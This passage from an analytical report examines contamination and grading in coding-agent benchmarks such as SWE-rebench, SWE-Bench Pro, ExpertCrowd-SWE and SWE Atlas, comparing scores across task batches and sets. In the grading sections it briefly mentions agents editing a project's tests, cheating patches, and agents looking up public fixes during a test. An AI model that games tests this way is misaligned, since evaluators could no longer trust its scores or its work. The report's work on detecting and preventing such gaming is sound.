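**Judging quality.** Instead of having people review each task, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether an issue is clear and whether its tests are fair. They trained it on ratings that OpenAI's reviewers had given by hand for SWE-bench Verified. On 413 held-out examples, the model predicted test fairness only weakly, with 67% accuracy compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Its 79% accuracy on clarity was no better than the 80% from always giving the more common answer. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method for a later dataset, in which three language models must all rate an issue as clear.

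SWE-rebench stores the creation dates of each issue and pull request and compares them with models' release dates. SWE-bench-Live records when each issue was opened, so users can select tasks from the period they need.

The first SWE-rebench benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 repositories. By June 2026 there were 860 tasks (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*). Monthly batches were small, with 47 tasks for November 2025 and 57 for February 2026. The maintainers then switched to larger, less frequent batches. One batch has 110 tasks and covers March, April and part of May (AI-Radar, 2026, *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*).

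SWE-bench-Live began with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and Zhang and colleagues planned to update it monthly. SWE-MERA, another live benchmark from 2025, also collects GitHub issues automatically. Its first release offered about 300 tasks from roughly 10,000 candidates.

### Scores change with the batch

SWE-rebench runs every model five times in the same simple scaffold, with some commercial agents added for reference. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 led the leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026) with 65.3% on the 57 tasks from February, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. The top ten systems scored between 60.0% and 65.3%, a difference of three tasks.

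The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6's score a margin of ±0.66 points, which covers the variation between its five runs on the same tasks. The standard error from having only 57 tasks is much larger, about 6 points.

Scores also changed a great deal from one month to the next. AI-Radar (2026) lists results for the 48 tasks from January, and six of the models also appear on the February leaderboard:

| Model | January tasks | February tasks | Change in points |
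|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |

Contamination cannot explain these gains, since it would raise scores on the older tasks. The February batch may have been easier, but the maintainers also changed the test. They removed a limit of 80 steps per task and took a worked example out of the prompt. For some tasks, they began telling agents the names of functions that the hidden tests call. This last change addresses the fault in the Pylint task, where an agent had to guess the name `get_annotation`. The published scores are not enough to determine how much each change contributed.

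### What a lower score on new tasks proves

Models often do much worse on new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold on both benchmarks with the same settings. It resolved 43.20% of Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live, the best result on their full set. Badertdinov and colleagues found a gap for all seven open models that they compared:

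| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

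Both groups of researchers suggest that contamination or overfitting may have inflated the Verified scores. One would expect the same gaps if the new tasks were harder or more often broken, and there are good reasons to think they are.

People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which is a subset of the original SWE-bench, and GPT-4o scored about twice as high on Verified as on the original. SWE-bench-Live had no such screening, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored a little under half as high on it as on Verified, so a difference in task selection could account for a gap of about this size. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic collection may also lower scores, because some tasks are poorly described or unsolvable.

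The fixes in SWE-bench-Live are also larger than those in the original SWE-bench. The average gold patch changes about 103 lines in 3.3 files, compared with about 33 lines in the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of the tasks whose fix changes fewer than five lines in one file. It resolved under 10% of the tasks whose fix changes three or more files or over 100 lines, and none whose fix changes seven or more files.

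But patch size probably does not explain the whole gap. The model's average on Verified, 43.20%, was close to its 48% on the smallest fixes in SWE-bench-Live, even though Verified contains many larger fixes. Clearer issue texts, fairer tests, more familiar repositories and memorization could each explain part of the rest.

The programming language of a task can affect scores as much as the task's date. Multi-SWE-bench is not a live benchmark, and it covers languages such as Java and Rust. Zhang and colleagues cite a best result of 19.32% on it, almost the same as on SWE-bench-Live.

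The score gap between old and new tasks is therefore not a measure of contamination. The effect of contamination can be larger than this gap, because new tasks can also be easier than old ones, which hides some of the benefit of having memorized the old ones.

A high score on new tasks is easier to interpret. GPT-5.2 resolved 64.4% of the February 2026 tasks. It came out in December 2025, so it cannot have learned those fixes in training. If it did not find them online, the result is good evidence that it can repair unfamiliar bugs in similar tasks.

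### Following one model across its cutoff

A better test for contamination compares one model's scores on tasks of the same kind from before and after its training cutoff. If memorization raises the scores, they should drop at about that date.

In an early example, LiveCodeBench found that some of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after the models' release in 2023, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT models stayed fairly stable. Problems on one contest site are more alike than GitHub issues from different projects, so differences in difficulty are less likely to explain a sudden drop in one developer's scores.

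Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for issue repair, sorting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results by the quarter in which users opened the issues. The resolve rate stayed roughly level from early 2024 to early 2025, apart from a slight, temporary dip at the end of 2024. They conclude that newer issues are not inherently harder.

The same results are also evidence about memorization, although the comparison was not designed to test it. Prathifkumar and colleagues put the model's cutoff at November 2024, so most of the tasks predate it and only those from the last few months are newer. If having the fixes in its training data had helped the model a lot, it should have done visibly worse on the tasks from early 2025. It did not, though those tasks may have been easier, which could have hidden the effect.

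This finding may not apply to SWE-bench Verified. The fixes in SWE-bench-Live had been public for less than a year when the model's training data ended, and they were not yet part of any well-known benchmark. Verified's fixes were years old, and copies had circulated with the benchmark since 2023.

Evaluators can also correct for difficulty with a second model. Let *A* be a model that may have trained on the old tasks and *B* a model that cannot have trained on either the old or the new ones. Then

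effect of exposure ≈ (*A*_old − *A*_new) − (*B*_old − *B*_new)

If the new tasks are harder, both models should lose points. Subtracting *B*'s loss from *A*'s estimates the part of *A*'s loss that difficulty does not explain. The estimate is rough because a strong and a weak model may lose different numbers of points on harder tasks.

Badertdinov and colleagues tested 13 setups on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025 (117 and 105 tasks, calculated from the published percentages). Four setups used models released in 2024, before either batch. Their scores averaged 1.9 points higher on the later batch, so it was probably slightly easier. The other nine used models released after March 1, 2025, whose training data might have included fixes for the January tasks. Their scores averaged 0.1 points lower on the later batch.

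The estimated effect of exposure is thus about 2 points, which could easily be chance with so few tasks. GPT-4.1 had the largest fall, from 31.1% to 26.7%, but exposure is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as June 2024, so the January tasks were also new to it.

Comparing the two DeepSeek models also partly controls for task difficulty. The March 2025 version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the March–April tasks. This would be consistent with the developer having tuned the newer version to Verified or exposed it to more of the answers. However, the newer version led by 2.6 points on the January tasks, so it may have trailed on the March–April tasks by chance, because of which tasks that batch contained.

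New tasks can also serve as controls in other experiments, as they did in the test of disguised repositories by Chen and colleagues.

### Unknown cutoffs

The cutoff rule depends on knowing when a model's training data ends, which developers do not always disclose. A published date may cover the main body of training data but not practice tasks that the developer added later. A company can also update a hosted model without changing its name, so the published date may no longer apply.

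SWE-rebench therefore uses each model's release date, which is public and later than its training cutoff. The leaderboard marks a result in red if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. This is safer but excludes many valid results. GPT-5.4's name includes the date March 5, 2026, so its score on the February tasks counts as potentially contaminated, although its training data may have ended months earlier.

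Entrants to the K Prize, a contest for open models, had to submit their models by March 12, 2025. The organizers then built the test from GitHub issues reported after that date, so nobody could train on the tasks or tune a system to them. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, launched the contest on the competition site Kaggle and offered $1 million for a score above 90%.

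The winner of the first K Prize round solved 7.5% of the tasks. When the organizers announced the result in July 2025, leading systems were scoring about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination may not explain most of that difference, because K Prize entries had to run offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the largest models. Running the winning entry on Verified under the same conditions would give a fairer comparison.

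### Familiar projects and public fixes

A new issue can still come from a project that is familiar to the model. Andriushchenko's page displays 100 of the 860 SWE-rebench tasks. Eight of those 100 are from SymPy, Astropy and xarray, which are also among SWE-bench's 12 repositories, and ten are from the database tool sqlglot. Yang and colleagues' experiment with SymPy suggested that familiarity with a project can help even if the model was not trained on the fix.

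The evidence from SWE-bench-Live is weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the other 1,103. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench's repositories, especially since those repositories are larger and should be harder to search. But the 4-point gap could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 3 points.

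Every task in a live benchmark also has a public fix before any agent attempts it, because the makers need the developers' patch and tests to build the task. An agent that searches the web could therefore find the fix, however recent the task is. SWE-rebench's maintainers turn off web search in Claude Code and Codex. The agent Junie had no equivalent setting, so the maintainers checked by hand that its runs had not relied on web searches beyond the original GitHub repository. Blocking the network during the test would be more reliable.

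### How long a batch lasts

A batch of tasks starts to age as soon as its makers publish it, because developers can then train new models on it. The same collection methods also produce training data. The *SWE-rebench V2* dataset contains 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, and its makers released it for training agents.

The total size of a live benchmark can therefore be misleading. If a model's training data runs to July 2026, none of the 860 tasks that SWE-rebench had published by June are newer than that data. They would still be useful for testing older models, for regression tests and for comparing a model's results on tasks from before and after its cutoff.

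Larger batches give more precise scores but include older tasks. At a resolve rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.6 points on 57 tasks and 4.8 points on 110. The oldest tasks in a three-month batch are more than two months old when the batch is released, so some may predate a recent model and have to be excluded from its evaluation.

Rapid replacement of tasks and models also makes progress hard to follow. SWE-rebench regularly retires older models, and its February 2026 leaderboard has no scores for 63 of the 97 systems it lists, including Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 scored 31.1% on the January 2025 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on the February 2026 tasks, but the rise reflects different tasks and looser limits on the agents as well as better models. Running a few of the same older models on every batch would help separate these effects. If an unchanged model gained 14 points from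 one batch to the next, as several did in early 2026, readers would know that a newer model's gain was not all due to the model itself.

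## Private and purpose-written tasks

Live benchmarks rely on tasks being newer than the model. Benchmark makers can also defend against leakage without relying on dates, either by keeping their tasks secret or by writing new tasks whose solutions never existed as public pull requests.

Developers cannot tune a model to a task that the benchmark's makers keep secret, but if the task comes from a public project, the model may still have trained on the project's fix. When the makers write a new task and publish it, no model can have trained on its solution before release, but later models may. A new task that stays secret avoids both problems, as does a secret task from code that was never public, but outsiders cannot check whether such tasks are fair.

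### The three sets of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Anyone can download it.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps it secret to test later whether developers have overfitted their models to the public set.
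- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that Scale AI bought from startups. The company publishes models' scores but has no legal right to release the code.

The open-source repositories all have copyleft (share-alike) licenses such as the GPL. Deng and colleagues reasoned that AI companies would avoid training on such code because of the legal risk. For the commercial set, the researchers relied on the code never having been public.

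Comparing scores on the public and held-out sets would provide good evidence of whether developers had tuned their systems to the public tasks or trained on copies of the benchmark. It would provide little evidence about memorized fixes, because the fixes in both sets are public, so memorization could raise both scores. According to Scale AI's page for the benchmark, Deng and colleagues will not put held-out results on the public leaderboards, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

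### Public and commercial scores

In the original paper, the best public score was 43.6% and the best commercial score was 17.8%. Much of that gap came from different limits on the agents. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 42.7% on the public set with a generous budget but 17.6% when limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. The early commercial runs appear to have had the tighter limits, so its commercial score of 9.1% should be compared with its public score of 17.6%.

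The table compares scores from similar conditions. The 2025 rows use the public scores obtained under the tighter limits. The 2026 rows come from Deng and colleagues' leaderboards as of September 2026, and those models ran in the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, on both sets.

| Model | Runs | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
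| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Every model did worse on the commercial set. GPT-5's drop, which has a standard error of about 2.7 points, is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller drops of the two Claude Opus models could be. Contamination of the public set would produce such drops, but so would harder tasks in the commercial set, where a startup's code may have little documentation and resemble few public projects. The commercial set may also contain more broken tasks.

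The uneven size of the drops is better evidence, since harder tasks should lower every model's score. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public set but trailed it by 3.7 on the commercial one. Later commits in the public containers probably do not explain this, because Opus 4.6's score fell more than GPT-5.4's when Gupta and colleagues removed them. GPT-5.4 may have had more exposure to the public projects, or it may be weaker at this kind of commercial code. Part of the reversal may also be due to chance, since each commercial score has a 95% interval of about ±6 points.

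### Whether copyleft licenses kept the code out

The license argument has only partly held up. In early 2026, OpenAI's probe found that models recalled SWE-bench Pro tasks less often and in less detail than SWE-bench Verified tasks, and that they reproduced no complete gold patches from Pro.

The licenses are only one possible reason. Pro's fixes average 107 changed lines, while 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two, by Deng and colleagues' count, and a long patch is harder to recall in full than a short one. Pro was also only five months old at the time, so fewer copies and posted solutions were available to train on. A fairer test of the licenses' effect would compare recall on Pro with recall on equally old, equally popular projects under permissive licenses.

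OpenAI found some contamination, so the licenses did not keep all of this material out of training data. The licenses also do not stop people from copying the code into other repositories, as AgentSeal's auditors found, or stop agents from looking up fixes during the test.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid public fixes altogether by having engineers write 100 new tasks. The engineers came from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance specialists. Thirty-nine worked on tasks, and 17 wrote the final 100.

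Each author chose a project they knew well and wrote a ticket, a short change request like one a senior engineer might give a colleague. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, and they had to solve the task themselves and keep the solution unpublished. A reviewer approved each draft before the author built the task. Ninety-eight of the tasks are new changes to public open-source projects, mostly starting from versions from August or September 2026. The median ticket is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

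An agent can earn partial credit. Each author divided the task into criteria, nearly all of which a program can check by using the software as an ordinary user would. Let *c*ᵢ be the score on criterion *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The basic score is then

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Two further rules can lower this score. If the agent fails a "blocker", a criterion the author considers essential, the score cannot exceed a cap such as 0.60. If it fails a "gate", such as a rule against editing the project's own tests, it scores zero. An agent that earns 0.8 on the weighted criteria would therefore drop to 0.60 if it failed a blocker with that cap, and to zero if it failed a gate.

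The software that builds each task rejects it unless the reference solution earns full credit and the unchanged code earns none. Some authors also supplied a different valid solution that the grader had to accept (35 tasks) or a cheating patch that it had to reject (30 tasks). The alternative solutions guard against overly strict tests like those in the Pylint task. Most tasks lack one or both of these two extra checks.

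Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task, without internet access:

| Model | Average score | 95% interval | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | ±4.3 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | ±3.3 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | ±3.7 | 3.0% |
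| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | ±3.5 | 1.0% |

The top two models are too close to separate, but both are clearly ahead of the rest. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Blockers and gates lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 3.7 points but did not change the ranking.

The share of runs with full credit is the figure closest to a resolve rate, and it is far below the scores of over 90% that leading models reach on SWE-bench Verified. This gap does not show that memorization produced the Verified scores, because the new tasks need much larger changes and Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 partly for their difficulty to current models. They also discarded and reran any run that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini. A user would count such a run as a failure, so the scores for those two models may be somewhat too high.

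A model can be familiar with a project even when the tasks are new. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the projects' existing code is probably in the models' training data. They published 24 of the tasks and kept 76 secret, so a later model that did unusually well on the published tasks compared with the secret ones might have trained on them. But judging by the spread of Claude Opus 5.5's scores, a gap of less than about 11 points between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

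### Other authored and company benchmarks

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. A hand-written program grades each task by checking how the software behaves, and agents work offline. Openflows' *DeepSWE* (2026) reports that the startup Datacurve released the benchmark as open source in May 2026. Models trained since then may have seen the tasks.

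Vrdoljak and colleagues note that four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on version 1.1 of DeepSWE. The same four scored between 32.5% and 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was third on DeepSWE but sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Exposure to the published DeepSWE tasks could explain some of the difference, but so could the benchmarks' different scaffolds, scoring rules and tasks.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition built the benchmark with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. The maintainers based tasks on series of related pull requests and on free-form requests, so some of the solutions may be public. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that a run scores zero if the agent unfairly consulted a source containing the solution. Grading combines tests with a maintainer's judgment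 of what would be good enough to merge, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. If an agent's code uses names that differ from those in the tests, a language model adapts the tests to the code. Cognition keeps the tasks secret but offers to evaluate other developers' models.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* takes its bug-fixing tasks from real pull requests that required developers to investigate a running program. Its instructions are short. For one feature, Snorkel AI shows a 639-character version of instructions that run to 6,008 characters in SWE-Bench Pro. An AI agent follows recipes from experts to write tests that suit each submitted solution. To count as "tasteful", a patch must also meet standards such as not being much longer than necessary. The dataset is on GitHub, so the benchmark's main advance is in grading rather than protection from contamination.

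Some companies instead make benchmarks from their own private code. InstaLILY's *Every merged PR is a benchmark* mentions that Ramp, a financial-technology company, mined one from its codebase. The tasks come from real work, and the fixes were never public. InstaLILY, which develops a coding agent called Lily, built a similar benchmark. For each task, the company restores its code to just before a real change, describes the problem in plain English, and checks the agent's work with tests and a panel of AI judges. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes a benchmark built from the company's service for interpreting medical lab results. Results on a company's own code are useful to that company, but they may not apply elsewhere.

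| Benchmark | Origin of tasks | Grading | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | New changes by engineers who know the project | Weighted checks with partial credit | 24 tasks public, 76 secret |
| DeepSWE | New changes, never submitted to the projects | Hand-written tests of behavior | Public |
| FrontierCode | Related pull requests and free-form requests | Tests and maintainers' quality criteria | Secret, but open to developers for evaluation |
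| Senior SWE-Bench | Real pull requests, for the bug tasks | Tests adapted to each solution, plus quality criteria | Public |
| Ramp's benchmark | Ramp's own code | – | Private |

### What the owners sell

Most of these owners either sell something to the developers whose models they rank or compete with those developers. Toptal benefits if AI developers decide they need expert engineers to write tasks. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) explains that Datacurve's business is building training data for coding models. Snorkel AI also sells data for training and evaluating AI systems. These companies have a reason to publish benchmarks that current models fail, because the failures create demand for more data.

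Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and, according to Cognition's *Research*, trains its own software-engineering models, so it is ranking its competitors on tasks that only it can inspect. Its SWE-2 model came last of six on FrontierCode 2.0, which is some evidence against favoritism.

Scale AI also sells training data, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in June 2025. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads both of Scale AI's Pro leaderboards. If Meta had trained the model on the commercial tasks, its score would probably drop unusually little from the public to the commercial set. It drops 10 points, which is similar to other models, so there is no sign of such training in the scores, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

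Ramp's interest is different because it mainly uses coding models. Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs* reports that Ramp's in-house agent writes 75% of the company's merged pull requests, so a misleading benchmark would cost Ramp money. Even so, Ramp has ties to the model developer OpenAI, whose *How Ramp engineers accelerate code review with Codex* (2026) presents it as a successful customer.

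### What secrecy leaves unsolved

Keeping tasks private prevents the public scrutiny that exposed the faults in Verified and Pro. OpenAI's audit of Pro covered only the public set. Pro's commercial tasks came from a similar process and may have similar faults, but outside researchers cannot check how many.

The same problem affects claims about a benchmark's quality. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's error rate is 81% lower than Pro's, but in one place they apply the figure to wrong solutions that pass and in another to all grading errors. Outsiders would need the tasks and the agents' patches to find out which is right.

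One FrontierCode task that Cognition has published shows how much a score can depend on the task author's judgment. The agent must add a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same output. The program behaves correctly, but the patch fails a blocker and scores zero. Lu and colleagues explain that a later change to the function would miss the remaining lines. Some engineers would consider this a serious flaw, and others would ask for a small correction. Readers can't make this assessment for the tasks that remain secret.

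Publishing part of a benchmark helps outsiders only a little in judging the quality of the rest. Suppose auditors found no faults in ExpertCrowd-SWE's 24 public tasks. Even if Toptal had picked those tasks at random, 10 of the other 76 could still be broken. If 10 of the 100 tasks were broken, a random sample of 24 would miss all 10 about 5.5% of the time.

Running the benchmark also reveals the tasks to the companies that host the models. In each of Vrdoljak and colleagues' runs, the instructions and any code the agent read passed through an inference gateway to the model's provider. The provider also receives its own model's attempt, which may be correct, but not the hidden grader or the reference solution. A contract can forbid training on this material, but the benchmark's owner has to trust the provider to obey it.

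Developers can also overfit to tasks they have never read if they see enough scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, and chance moves each score by about one percentage point. The best of the 20 will score nearly two points above their true average. If the owner also reveals which tasks each version passed, the developer can learn more about what works on those tasks.

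InstaLILY saw such a false gain on its own benchmark, whose tasks had stayed private. It tried three changes to its agent's prompt on 14 tasks, and the best appeared to raise the score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. In new runs, the same change lowered the score by 0.01.

### Custodians, submission limits and retired tasks

An independent custodian that neither sells nor trains models would hold the tasks and run the tests. This would remove the owner's conflict of interest, as long as the task writers did not keep copies for other uses. The custodian could also let auditors inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share they found broken. For Pro's commercial set, whose code Scale AI cannot legally release, this may be the only practical way to get an outside audit.

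A custodian of private tasks could run models with downloadable weights on its own machines, so that no provider saw the tasks. For closed models, the custodian would still depend on the provider's promise not to keep the tasks or train on them.

Limiting submissions would mainly address overfitting to scores. A developer allowed to enter one system per release could not submit 20 and report only the one that scored highest by chance. The limit would also give a provider fewer chances to collect the tasks, although a single run can be enough. Developers would need other tasks for everyday testing, such as ExpertCrowd-SWE's public ones.

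Publishing retired tasks would let outsiders find faults and recalculate old scores. If the owner had also published a cryptographic hash of the tasks at the start (a short code that changes if anyone edits them), outsiders could confirm that these were the tasks the models had attempted. These checks would come too late for anyone who had already chosen a model based on a faulty score. Repeating them would also take a lot of work, because the owner has to replace each task it publishes. At FrontierCode's minimum of 40 hours per task, 50 replacements would take 2,000 hours of maintainers' work.

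## Reading several benchmarks together

Even an issue-repair benchmark with secret tasks, fair tests and no leaks would measure only one kind of programming. A second benchmark can show how a model does at other work. It can also cast doubt on the first score, for example if a model's lead disappears on newer tasks.

### What a clean score leaves out

SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small bug fixes. Brand and Denain report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactoring. Fixes that reviewers estimated would take under 15 minutes change five lines on average, and those estimated to take one to four hours change about 50. Five repositories supply more than 80% of the tasks.

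SWE-bench Verified's selection process favors small, well-defined problems. Pull requests that change a project's tests tend to fix isolated bugs, and OpenAI's reviewers removed issues with unclear descriptions. Working engineers often get vague requests, and they must also design features and reorganize old code, which the benchmark seldom tests.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

Hidden tests check how code behaves, but maintainers also want readable code that follows their project's conventions. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the repositories in Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, and 265 of those patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, without knowing which patches came from people.

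The maintainers accepted 68% of the original patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Some rejections therefore reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their resolve rates (34.9 points without it), and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue. These faulty patches are further evidence that the benchmark's tests are too weak, as Yu, Cao and colleagues found when they strengthened the tests.

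The size of the gap is uncertain. The 68% comes from 47 patches, so it has a margin of about 13 points either way, and METR's intervals don't include that margin. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the original patches. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems and does not claim the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for 2026 models.

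METR also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than resolve rates. This is weak evidence that progress on the benchmark overstates progress in usable code. The difference is not significant at the 5% level, and it falls to 4.1 points when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

### Work beyond issue repair

SWE Atlas, the benchmark by Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI, tests three other kinds of work in 18 open-source repositories. It has 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 tasks in which the agent writes tests, and 70 refactoring tasks.

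The benchmark's software grades the agent's tests by running them on the working code, then running them again with the code being tested replaced by a stand-in that does nothing. Good tests pass on the working code and fail on the stand-in. In one task, the stand-in for a function that processes email returned 0. GPT-5.4 had tested a case in which the function should return 0 and leave the mailbox unchanged, so its tests passed with the stand-in too. In all three kinds of task, a language model also checks the agent's work against a list of requirements written by experts, such as removing old code after a refactoring.

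Raghavendra and colleagues ran leading models both in their developers' own scaffolds and in the minimal scaffold mini-swe-agent:

| Model | Scaffold | All tasks | Codebase questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 43.5% | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 41.9% | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 34.9% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
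| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 25.2% | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-swe-agent | 38.9% | 36.0% | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | mini-swe-agent | 38.0% | 36.3% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mini-swe-agent | 31.8% | 30.0% | 36.1% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | mini-swe-agent | 23.7% | 13.5% | 29.8% | 34.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, more than twice its score on SWE Atlas. SWE Atlas tests different work and grades it more strictly, so the gap is not evidence that the Verified score was inflated. On the refactoring tasks, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the time if the tests alone had counted. The experts' requirements lowered those pass rates by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points, a result similar to METR's.

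Models with similar scores on issue repair can differ on other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro after Gupta and colleagues removed the later history, but it answered fewer than half as many codebase questions on SWE Atlas. A team that wants help understanding an unfamiliar project would learn more from the SWE Atlas result.

### Comparing two models on two benchmarks

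Suppose an evaluator suspects that model A has seen the answers to an old benchmark. The evaluator can run A and another model, B, on both the old benchmark and a new one, and calculate the same difference used earlier to correct for the difficulty of new tasks:

(*A*_old − *A*_new) − (*B*_old − *B*_new)

The result is also the amount by which A's lead over B shrinks between the two benchmarks. With invented scores:

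| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| B | 65% | 50% | 15 |

The result is 30 − 15 = 15 points. A leads by 15 points on the old benchmark and ties with B on the new one. The evaluator would see this if the two models were equally capable and A had gained 15 points from memorized answers.

But the table could look the same without leakage. Perhaps the old benchmark contains Python bugs, the new one contains features written in Go, and A is better at Python. Its 15-point lead would then reflect a real skill that the new benchmark does not test.

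A ceiling can also produce a difference of 15 points. Suppose that a fifth of the old tasks are impossible and that both models solve all the others, so both score 80%. On a new benchmark without faulty tasks, A scores 50% and B scores 65%. The calculation gives (80 − 50) − (80 − 65) = 15, although neither model has memorized any tasks. B was already the better model, but the old benchmark couldn't measure its advantage because both models had reached the highest possible score.

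A result of zero would not prove that the scores are unaffected by leakage either. If memorization had raised both models' old scores by 15 points, the two effects would cancel out.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro can be hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on the commercial set than on the public set, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower. The difference between these drops is 10.9 points, with a standard error of about 5 points, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

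SWE Atlas provides another check on whether memorized fixes explain GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.6 on the public set of Pro. With mini-swe-agent, the scaffold also used for the Pro scores, GPT-5.4 led by 6.2 points on SWE Atlas, close to its 7.2-point lead on the public set. If memorized Pro fixes had produced most of that lead, it should have shrunk on SWE Atlas, which has different tasks, so memorized fixes look less likely to be the explanation. But SWE Atlas also uses public projects with copyleft licenses, so greater familiarity with public code could have helped GPT-5.4 on both benchmarks. Of the three sets of tasks, only the commercial set removes this advantage.

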